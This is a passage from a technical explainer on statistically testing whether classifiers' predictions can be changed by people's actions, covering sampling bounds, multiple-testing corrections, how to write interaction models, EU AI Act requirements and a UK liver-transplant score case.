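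Cheon and colleagues checked the method on the German credit data, where they could list every reachable input and calculate the true responsiveness of an XGBoost classifier's predictions. They set $\tau$ to 0.1 and $\alpha$ to 0.05. With 30 draws per person, the estimates were off by 4.4 percentage points on average. The test never wrongly classified a prediction as unresponsive, and it detected 88.0% of the predictions whose true responsiveness was 5% or less.

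These results are better than the theory guarantees, probably because of the data. If all of those predictions had a responsiveness of exactly 5%, 30 draws would detect only 21% of them. A rate of 88% implies that most were at or very near zero, where detection is almost certain. The absence of false alarms suggests that few people were just above the threshold. A classifier with many predictions whose responsiveness is between 5% and 15% would need a much larger sample. Because the check depends on a complete list, it covers only discrete features and gives no direct evidence about continuous ones.

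### When the reachable set is wrong

Both methods assume the reachable set is correct, but the tester may have left out a limit or added one that doesn't exist. A worst-case test, which checks whether any change succeeds, can still give the right result despite some of these mistakes.

| Error in the set | Some input reaches the target | No input reaches the target |
|---|---|---|
| Too large (contains impossible inputs) | Inconclusive | Conclusive: the prediction is fixed |
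| Too small (lacks possible inputs) | Conclusive: the prediction can change | Inconclusive |

To conclude that a prediction is fixed, a tester has to search the whole set of inputs that the interaction model allows. Finding one input that changes the prediction, even in a sample, is enough to show that it isn't fixed.

Averages have no such protection. Suppose an operator has ten possible changes and one of them gets his bot labelled "human". His responsiveness is 10%, which fails a limit of 5%. Now suppose the tester forgets a constraint and adds 90 impossible changes, all of which fail. The rate drops to 1 in 100, and the detector passes. If all 90 had succeeded, the rate would have risen to 91%. In general, if a share $w$ of the inputs in the enlarged set is real, the measured rate is

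$$\rho_{\text{measured}} = w\,\rho_{\text{real}} + (1-w)\,\rho_{\text{added}}$$

so the error can go in either direction. Drawing more inputs doesn't help, because the estimate only gets closer to the wrong number.

This is a likely reason why the bot study found no gameable predictions with the convex approximation, instead of 57.1%. That is an inference, since Cheon and colleagues don't break the result down in this way. The approximation keeps every allowed input, so it can't remove a successful change. A worst-case test on the larger set would have found at least as many vulnerable accounts as one on the exact set. The drop must come from the average, because the added inputs failed often enough to push the share of successes below 5%. The rejection step in the sampling algorithm prevents this by discarding the added inputs before they reach the classifier, provided that the limits are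 correct.

### Weighting some actions more heavily

Equal weights can make a test slow to find a weakness in a small part of the action set. Of the 34,800 possible increases for the earlier bot account with 200 tweets, only 100 add a hundred tweets or fewer. If the tester draws 299 increases with equal probability, she has a 42% chance of trying none of those 100.

The reweighting mentioned earlier, called importance sampling, lets her draw small increases more often. The estimate becomes

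$$\hat\rho_q = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(a_i)}{q(a_i)}\; \mathbb{1}\big[f(x'_i) \in \hat{Y}_x\big]$$

where $p$ is the equal probability of each action and $q$ is the probability with which she actually draws it. Suppose she takes half of her draws from the 100 small increases, and that these are exactly the ones that fool the detector. Ten draws will then almost certainly include a success. Each success counts for only (1/34,800) / (0.5/100) = 0.0057, so the estimate still averages 0.29%, the true equal-weight share.

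Cheon and colleagues don't use this by default because the tester needs a good $q$ for every starting point, and because it fails if $q$ is zero for any allowed action. If she drew only small increases, she would never see a weakness to large ones, and no correction could reveal it. She would also need a different confidence bound, because the exact binomial bound no longer applies when each success counts for some fraction instead of 1.

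In this example, 0.29% is correct but a poor measure of gaming, because the account easily passes a 5% limit even though every small increase defeats the detector. The tester could instead weight actions by how likely operators are to choose them and leave out the correction. If half of their attempts were small increases, responsiveness would be 50%. The binomial bound would apply again, because each draw counts as 0 or 1. But the result would be only as good as the evidence on what operators do, and they might change their habits once the platform deployed the detector. Without such evidence, a worst-case search aimed at the suspicious changes is a better test for gaming than either average.

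### Testing many people at once

A 5% risk of error per person adds up over a whole data set. Suppose 1,000 denied applicants all have a responsiveness of exactly 10%. If the tester draws 29 inputs for each applicant, she will wrongly report a rate below 10% for about 47 of them.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides $\alpha$ by the number of tests. With 1,000 applicants, each test uses $\alpha = 0.00005$, and the chance of any false claim is at most 5%. The minimum sample depends on the logarithm of $\alpha$, so it grows much more slowly than the number of tests. At a threshold of 10%, it rises from 29 draws without the correction to 94 with it. For all 29,400 people in the New York data, it would be 127. Cheon and colleagues mention a correction as an option for that study.

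Holm's method gives the same guarantee and misses fewer cases. It compares the smallest p-value with $\alpha$ divided by the number of tests, the next with $\alpha$ divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The less strict Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false claims among all claims made, so a tester who flags 1,000 people at a 5% level should expect up to about 50 of them to be mistakes. That is acceptable for judging whether a classifier has a widespread problem. If the bank will tell particular applicants that nothing they do can help, Holm's method is safer.

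Correcting for multiple tests without taking extra draws can hide real problems. In the liver-transplant test, Cheon and colleagues tested each simulated patient under three interaction models. They then used Holm's method to find patients for whom the score predicted longer survival after a cancer diagnosis under at least one model. For patients aged 40 to 59, this fault appeared in more than 50% of cases under each of two models taken separately. After the correction, only 12% of the patients were still flagged, which the researchers attribute to a lack of statistical power.

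The settings the researchers describe can't have produced even the 12%. They give a threshold of 1% and 30 draws per patient, far below the 299 that such a test requires. If the true rate were 1%, there would be a 74% chance that all 30 draws fail, so 30 failures don't show that the rate is lower. A threshold of 10% would not explain the figures either, because Holm's method with three tests needs at least 39 draws to flag anyone. Some part of the description must differ from what the researchers ran, and the percentages are hard to interpret until they clarify it.

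Sampling people as well as their actions adds another source of error. Lawless and colleagues drew 100 random points from each region of their three data sets and compared the results with those of ReVer, their exact method. In 12.3% of the HELOC regions, all 100 points had a way to reach the target, although the region also contained points with fixed predictions. If none of 100 sampled points has a fixed prediction, we can be 95% confident only that less than about 3% of the region has one. If the true share is 1%, a sample of 100 will miss it 37% of the time. Testing only the points with the highest and lowest scores did worse on HELOC, missing fixed predictions in 16.8% of regions.

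The opposite error was more common in the Twitter data. Judging by the samples, 5 of the 20 regions appeared to consist entirely of fixed predictions, but the exact method confirmed only one. A platform that relied on the samples would have wrongly concluded that no account in the other four regions could change its prediction.

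## How is an interaction model chosen and checked for one application?

The studies of bots, credit and sentencing all began with an interaction model that the researchers had written for the purpose. A tester with a new application has to write one herself, which means answering seven questions:

1. Who or what changes the input?
2. Over what period?
3. Which features can change, and within what limits?
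4. What follows from a change?
5. How much weight does each action get?
6. Which output is the target?
7. What rate is acceptable?

This order is useful because answering the early questions settles some of the later ones. Cheon and colleagues mention testers who disagree about whether an applicant's number of dependants can change. The testers may be disagreeing about the time period, since the number can easily change in five years but is unlikely to change in a week.

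Answering the last question usually takes two numbers, one that applies to each input and one that applies to the whole population. The bot study used 5% for each prediction and 10% for the detector as a whole. If a platform reports only one of them, readers cannot tell how strict the test was.

### One lending classifier, two tests

Suppose a bank uses a classifier with the 36 features of the German credit data. The bank worries that the classifier shuts some people out and that applicants can trick it. The preclusion column below follows the limits that Cheon and colleagues wrote for these data and meant to be indisputable. The limits in the gaming column are invented for the same bank.

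| Choice | Test for preclusion | Test for gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Source of change | A denied applicant going about her life | A denied applicant who wants approval without becoming more likely to repay |
| Period | Up to seven years | One week |
| Features that can change | Time at address, employment, checking and savings accounts, guarantor, instalment history | Checking and savings accounts, guarantor, stated purpose of the loan |
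| What follows | Age rises with time at an address or in a job | Nothing |
| Weights | None, since one successful change settles the question | None, for the same reason |
| Target output | Approve | Approve |
| Acceptable result | Every denied applicant can reach the target | No denied applicant can reach the target |

The published limits don't name a period, but they let an applicant who has just moved add seven years at her address, so they cover at least that long. A finding of preclusion is therefore strong, because nothing the applicant does in seven years will help. The opposite finding is weak, because it counts an applicant as able to change the prediction even if she could get approved only after seven years at one address, and few people would call that recourse.

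The purpose of the loan is free in the gaming test and locked in the other. An applicant who needs money for her business can't honestly turn it into a car loan, but she can lie and tick the box for a car. Whether a feature can change in a gaming test therefore depends on how well the bank checks it. The table locks time at address because an applicant can't add a year to it in a week. If the bank believes whatever she writes on the form, time at address should be free in the gaming test.

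These choices affect how much work the tests take. A young applicant at the bottom of every scale has 1,152 reachable inputs in the preclusion test. In the gaming test, each of her accounts has three possible states, the guarantor field has two, and there are four possible purposes if the form makes her choose exactly one. That gives 3 × 3 × 2 × 4 = 72 inputs, so the bank can check them all instead of sampling.

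The savings account can change in both tests, and the two acceptable results conflict. If the classifier approves the applicant as soon as her savings pass a threshold, she can reverse her denial by saving, but so can somebody who keeps her brother's money in the account for a week. No choice of interaction model resolves this. The bank could instead change the feature, for example to the average balance over the past 26 weeks. Depositing $2,600 for one week would then raise the feature by only $100, while somebody who really saves would still pass the threshold eventually.

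When the bank is unsure whether an action is possible, whether to allow it depends on what the bank wants to prove. If it wants to show that a denial cannot be changed, or that nobody can game the classifier, it should allow the doubtful action. If it wants to convince a sceptical developer that the classifier can be gamed, it needs a successful change that everybody accepts as possible. Kothari and colleagues describe the gaming test in the second way.

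### Who can supply the answers?

Filling in the whole table takes several sources. The data dictionary and the bank's lending policy define each feature, including details such as when an earlier application drops off the record. Loan officers know what applicants tend to do between applications, and fraud investigators know which entries on the form nobody verifies. Applicants know their own limits, and can sort or rank the features before they get any advice, as Budde and colleagues propose. The bank's logs contain the sequence of entries for everyone who has applied more than once.

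The developer of the classifier shouldn't answer the seven questions alone, because it is easy to choose answers that make the classifier look better than it is. A preclusion test misses fixed predictions if the interaction model allows too many actions, and a classifier looks safe from gaming if the model allows too few. The bank can limit the temptation to choose such answers by writing down all seven before anybody sees a result.

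Experts' guesses about quantities can be far off. In the Kenyan phone study, guesses implied costs that differed by a factor of about 1.5 across seven behaviours, while the measured costs differed by a factor of about 100. The guesses still helped somewhat in designing a rule for predicting income. Björkegren and colleagues estimated that, once people knew the formula, the rule's expected error would be $3.64, compared with $3.88 for a rule that ignored manipulation and $3.59 for one based on the measured costs. For a rule that predicted intelligence, the guesses brought no improvement and the measured costs hardly any. All of these errors come from the researchers' model of behaviour, and nobody tried out the rules based on guesses.

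### Weighting tests by expected use

Software engineers face a similar choice of weights when they measure how reliable a program is. One common method is to draw up an operational profile, which lists what users do with the program and how often they do each thing, and then to draw test cases in the same proportions. Suppose 90% of visits to a bank's website are to check a balance, 9% to make a payment and 1% to close an account, and the site fails in 0.1%, 1% and 20% of these cases. The profile gives a failure rate of

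$$0.90 \times 0.1\% + 0.09 \times 1\% + 0.01 \times 20\% = 0.38\%$$

Equal weights would give 7%, mostly because closing an account is broken, but the bank's customers will experience the 0.38%.

An operational profile suits routine changes and noise, where the tester wants to know how often something will happen. For example, a bank that reviews its customers' credit every year could use its logs to estimate how many will lose approval at the next review. It would sample changes in proportion to how often last year's customers made them, and use the share of sampled cases that lost approval as its forecast.

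A profile can give the wrong answer when testing for preclusion. Suppose only one applicant in 500 finds a guarantor, and a certain applicant would be approved only if she found one. The profile gives that action a weight of 0.2%, so a test with a threshold of 1% would count her denial as fixed, even though finding a guarantor would reverse it. For gaming, a profile recorded before the platform deployed its detector will be out of date soon after deployment, because operators repeat whatever works. The equal weights that Cheon and colleagues use by default partly avoid both problems, but they don't estimate how often each action will occur.

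An operational profile also specifies how to weight the starting points, which an interaction model leaves open. Cheon and colleagues averaged over harmful requests to language models, drawing the requests from a benchmark with 44 categories of harm. Real users ask for some kinds of harm far more often than others, so a company that wants to know how often its own model will comply would have to weight the categories by how often its users request each one.

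### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk and requires them to be robust, but it leaves most of the seven questions open. The European Commission's *Article 15* page gives the text as it stood before an amendment in July 2026. That text requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from interaction with people. A separate paragraph requires resilience against unauthorised outsiders who exploit a system's vulnerabilities, and mentions inputs designed to cause a mistake. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read the first paragraph as covering unintended causes and the second as covering deliberate ones.

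That division roughly matches the one between noise and gaming, though some cases fit it badly. An applicant who fills her savings account with borrowed money is acting deliberately, but the bank invited her to apply, so it isn't obvious that she is an unauthorised outsider. Preclusion, where a classifier denies somebody whatever she does, fits even worse. Such a classifier is as resilient as possible, so a lender could satisfy the robustness article and still leave some applicants with no way to be approved.

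The article on risk management is more useful to a tester. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, developers must test high-risk systems before putting them on the market, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they defined beforehand. A rate such as "fewer than 5% of the allowed changes succeed, with 95% confidence" fits this description, but the article doesn't set the rate.

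The National Law Review reports that the July amendment postponed the high-risk rules for credit assessment from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, which gives lenders more time to prepare. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the rules apply from 2 August 2028, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). Technical standards could eventually supply more detail, and a system that conforms to them is presumed to comply with the rules. By October 2026, however, only one of the standards requested for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covers quality management.

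### Comparing the limits with repeated records

A tester can use records of the same people at two dates to find errors in an interaction model. The tester subtracts each person's earlier record from the later one and checks whether an allowed action and its downstream effects could have produced the difference. If not, either the model's limits or one of the records is wrong.

Suppose 10,000 people applied to the bank twice within a year, and the interaction model locks the number of dependants and lets age only increase. The tester finds that the number of dependants changed for 420 people, so the lock is wrong for a period of a year. The tester also finds 6 people whose recorded age fell. These lower ages are surely typing mistakes, so the one-way limit on age can stay, but such mistakes belong in a test for noise.

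Finding no forbidden changes proves less. If none of 299 pairs of records breaks a limit, the same formula that sets the minimum number of draws gives 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such pairs do, but a change that breaks the limit is still possible. Nobody had a reason to evade a new bot detector before it existed, so older records will contain few of the changes that bot operators will try once it is in use.

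The bank's records also show changes only for denied applicants who applied again, and many of them did so because their finances had improved. This does little harm when the bank is deciding which changes are possible, because one reliable record of a change is enough to allow that feature to change in the model. It matters much more if the bank also takes its weights from these records, because it will then overestimate how often denied applicants improve.

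Records can also test downstream effects. The interaction model for liver patients assumes that 30% of those who develop cancer also develop kidney complications, so among 200 patients who develop cancer, the tester should expect about 60 with complications, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{200 \times 0.3 \times 0.7} \approx 6.5$. Finding 90 would be strong evidence that 30% is too low. She would still need to compare these patients with similar patients who didn't develop cancer, because some of the 90 would have had kidney trouble anyway, and the interaction model should include only the complications that the cancer adds.

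Equal weights are the one part of the model that no record can confirm or refute.

Kothari, Lawless, Cheon and their colleagues could not make such a comparison because the credit, sentencing and Twitter data they used describe each person or account only once. *Prediction under interventions* (2023) reports a related check in medicine, using the records of 43,190 people who joined the American waiting list for liver transplants. It tests a model that predicts a patient's risk over the next three years if she gets a transplant now and if she never gets one. The average predicted risk was 11.7% with a transplant and 54.1% without. No patient does both, so the "observed" outcomes for each option are estimates. The predicted survival curves were close to these estimates on average, although the curve for patients without a transplant was slightly too low.

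The same model was much worse at telling patients apart. The c-index, the probability of ranking a random pair of patients correctly, was 0.749 without a transplant and 0.561 with one, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A tester who checks downstream effects should therefore compare individuals as well as averages. The study concerns what happens to patients after a treatment, not how a classifier's inputs change, so it offers a way to check an interaction model but no evidence that any existing one is right.

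### Small trials with payments

When records contain too few examples of a change, a tester can pay people to make it. The Kenyan experiment is the clearest model for such a trial. In any given week, Björkegren and colleagues offered no incentives to roughly a third of participants, so that they could separate the effect of a payment from ordinary weekly variation. They set the highest payments so that someone who already did more of a behaviour than 90% of people would just reach the maximum, because participants gain nothing from doing more after that point. Participants also had to accept each week's challenge before they saw it. Otherwise people who disliked a task could have declined it, and the task would have looked easier than it is.

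A bank could run a much smaller experiment, offering 100 randomly chosen customers a bonus if their savings exceed a threshold on a certain day and recording the balances of 100 others who get no offer. If 30 customers pass the threshold in the first group and 10 in the second, the offer raised the share of customers above the threshold by 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9 to 31. The bank could check the balances again a month later to see whether the money stayed. If most of it left the next day, the savings feature belongs in the gaming test as well as the preclusion test.

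The bank can learn only about the actions it pays for, and only at stakes it can afford. It should also avoid paying people for actions that could hurt them. Björkegren and colleagues ruled out prediction targets that might encourage unhealthy behaviour such as gambling.

Their model of behaviour ranked the disclosed rules better than it predicted their errors. They suggest that the method works by avoiding rules that are prone to manipulation, so the manipulation costs may not need to be exact. This is encouraging for a tester who only wants to choose between classifiers, but less reassuring for one who has to report an error rate. The ranking was also not a fully independent check, because the researchers monitored the rules' performance during the experiment while deciding how much variation between people to assume.

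### When experts disagree

Records and trials won't settle every dispute. One loan officer may think that applicants can find a guarantor whenever they need one, while another thinks that most never will. Cheon and colleagues recommend testing the classifier under a family of interaction models, written $\mathcal{I}$, and looking at the highest and lowest responsiveness in the family:

$$\rho^{\text{all}}(x) = \max_{I \in \mathcal{I}} \rho_I(x), \qquad \rho^{\text{any}}(x) = \min_{I \in \mathcal{I}} \rho_I(x)$$

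If $\rho^{\text{all}}$ is below the threshold, responsiveness is low under every model, so the dispute doesn't affect the result. If only $\rho^{\text{any}}$ is below it, responsiveness is low under at least one model but not all. For example, if three models give values of 0, 0.04 and 0.30, then $\rho^{\text{any}}$ is 0 and $\rho^{\text{all}}$ is 0.30, so only $\rho^{\text{any}}$ is below a threshold of 0.05.

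The tester should draw the more cautious conclusion, which depends on whether a low value is bad or good. For a loan applicant whose target is "approve", a low value means preclusion, so the tester flags the prediction if any model gives a low value. For a bot whose target is "human", a low value means safety, so the tester certifies the prediction only if every model gives a low value. With the three values above, the tester would flag the applicant and not certify the bot.

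The two rules need different statistics. A tester who flags under any of three models has three chances to make a mistake, so she must correct for multiple tests. At a threshold of 1%, the Bonferroni correction raises the minimum sample for each model from 299 draws to 408.

Certifying needs no such correction. A certificate is false if the true rate is too high under at least one model. To issue it, the tester must still get a passing result for that model, which happens at most 5% of the time, and adding more models can only make a false certificate harder to issue. The drawback is that safe predictions may also fail. If three independent tests each have an 80% chance of passing a safe prediction, it will pass all three only 51% of the time.

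Some families are easier to test than they look. If the models differ only in how many actions they allow, and each allows everything that the stricter ones do, a worst-case test needs only the two extremes. A denial that is fixed under the loosest limits is fixed under all of them, and a denial that somebody can change under the strictest limits is changeable under all of them. If the models differ only in the probability $q$ of one downstream effect, responsiveness is

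$$\rho(q) = (1-q)\,\rho_{\text{without}} + q\,\rho_{\text{with}}$$

This is a straight line, so its highest and lowest values lie at the ends of the range. A tester who believes that between 20% and 40% of patients develop kidney complications only needs to run the test at 20% and 40%. This shortcut doesn't work for equal-weight averages over different action sets.

Flagging a prediction when any one model in the family makes it fixed works only if every model in the family is plausible. An interaction model that allows no changes makes every denial a fixed prediction, so one very strict expert could get every denied applicant flagged. At the other extreme, one very imaginative expert could prevent any detector from being certified. The tester should ask for a reason or an example before adding a model to the family, and report which models produced each flag. Cheon and colleagues accept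 that a test over a whole family may sometimes support no reliable claim. This result is still useful because the bank can learn from it which dispute to resolve before deploying the classifier.

### The UK liver-transplant score

Cheon and colleagues applied the flagging rule to the Transplant Benefit Score, which the UK introduced in 2018 to match donor livers to patients. The score estimates how long a patient would live with a transplant and subtracts how long she would live without one. For the part without a transplant, the estimate has the form

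$$f_{\text{need}}(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} S_0(t)^{\exp(\beta^\top (x - \mu))}$$

Here $S_0(t)$ is the probability that a typical patient survives to time $t$, $\mu$ contains the typical values of the features, and $\beta$ contains their weights. For a typical patient the exponent is 1. If a patient's features double the exponent, a survival probability of 0.8 becomes 0.8², or 0.64. Adding up the probabilities gives the expected survival time up to $T$.

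The score uses one version of this formula for patients with cancer and another for patients without, each with its own $S_0$, $\beta$ and $\mu$. The cancer version doesn't have to predict shorter survival. Attia and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in 2023 that predicted survival can rise when a patient gets cancer. Suppose the score predicts that a patient without cancer will survive 900 days without a transplant and 1,500 with one, a benefit of 600 days. If she gets cancer and these predictions change to 1,000 and 1,450, the benefit falls to 450 days and she moves down the list, although she is now sicker.

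To see how widespread the fault is, Cheon and colleagues simulated 1,000 patients without cancer, aged 30 to 80, whose blood values roughly matched those of an earlier simulated cohort. They then gave each patient cancer and checked whether their predicted survival without a transplant fell, as it should. The action set the diagnosis and the number and size of the tumours. The researchers could not be sure what else would change, so they used three interaction models.

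| Interaction model | What changes besides the cancer | Patients aged 40–59 with the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Nothing | Over 50% |
| Random effects | Sodium falls by 2 to 5 units, INR (a measure of slow clotting) rises by 0.1 to 0.3, and AFP (a protein that liver tumours often release) takes a value from 100 to 1,000 | About 10% |
| Causal effects | Kidney complications with probability 0.3, a hospital stay with probability 0.4 | Over 50% |

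The random-effects model probably hides the fault because it also changes sodium and INR, always towards worse liver disease, and these changes can shorten predicted survival on their own. A patient's prediction may then look sensible because her sodium fell, even though the score still increases her predicted survival because she has cancer. The deterministic model avoids this by changing only the cancer inputs. Using only the random-effects model would have missed most of the affected patients in this age group, which is a good argument for testing a family of models.

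The causal-effects model should also hide some faults, but it seems to have hidden few. If the two complications occur independently, 58% of the draws include at least one. So if a patient's predicted survival almost never fell, it must have stayed as high even when kidney trouble or a hospital stay was added to her cancer. The formula for cancer patients may give these complications very little weight.

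Cheon and colleagues then corrected for multiple tests and flagged every patient who showed the fault under at least one of the three models.

| Age | Patients flagged |
|---|---|
| Under 39 | 99.9% |
| 40–59 | 12% |
| Over 60 | 74% |

Most patients in the middle group who had the fault lost their flag in the correction, so the group's low figure doesn't mean that the score works well for them. The exact shares are uncertain because the stated 30 draws per patient are too few to show a rate below 1%. The fault is not in doubt, since Attia and colleagues had already found it.

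For the deterministic model, a tester doesn't need a sample. In the formula above, predicted survival moves in one direction as the tumour grows, provided that size enters it as a plain number. A tester could therefore check whether any permitted cancer shortens the prediction with six calculations per patient, using the smallest and largest permitted tumour for each of the three tumour counts.

Cheon and colleagues wrote their interaction models after other people had found the fault. They say that their method could have caught it during development, which is plausible, since any doctor would accept that cancer should not lengthen predicted survival. But the original developers would have had to think of changing the diagnosis while keeping the rest of the patient the same, and it is hard to know whether they would have.

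### Blind spots that experts share

Models written by the same experts may leave out the same things. All three liver models hold albumin (a blood protein) and ascites (fluid in the abdomen) fixed, although both often get worse as liver disease advances. When such models agree, a result caused by a shared omission can be mistaken for a real finding. Suppose each of three experts has a 20% chance of overlooking a certain action. All three will miss it 0.8% of the time if they overlook it independently, but 20% of the time if they trained together and always overlook the same actions. In the second case, three models give no more assurance than one.

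The objection is much weaker against flags than against certificates. One sound model is enough to establish a fault, so the liver score is still at fault despite the missing albumin. A certificate requires every action that matters to appear in at least one model in the family. The Twitter model, for example, locks the number of followers, yet people can buy followers for a few dollars. If every model in a family shares this lock, their agreement is no evidence about how the classifier handles an operator who buys followers.

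Testers can partly address this by relaxing the limits that nobody disputes as well as the disputed ones, using the same procedure that traced fixed predictions in the New York data to age and drug abuse. If a detector still passes when the number of followers can change, it doesn't matter whether the experts were right to lock that number. If it fails, the testers know that their certificate depends on that assumption, and they can find out what followers cost. The bank or platform can also ask people with different experience to add their own models. A rejected applicant or a former spammer may know about actions that no data scientist would list, and because the limits are in writing, she can point to the one that is wrong.

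Relaxing limits only helps with features already in the model and changes that somebody can describe. It wouldn't have revealed that a bank's staff sometimes delete an earlier application when a customer complains, unless somebody had thought to unlock that feature. Such actions tend to be discovered once the classifier is in use. Kothari and colleagues recommend repeating the test for new people after deployment, and a bank can check its new records against the limits at the same time. A recorded change that the interaction model rules out may well be the earliest sign of an overlooked action.
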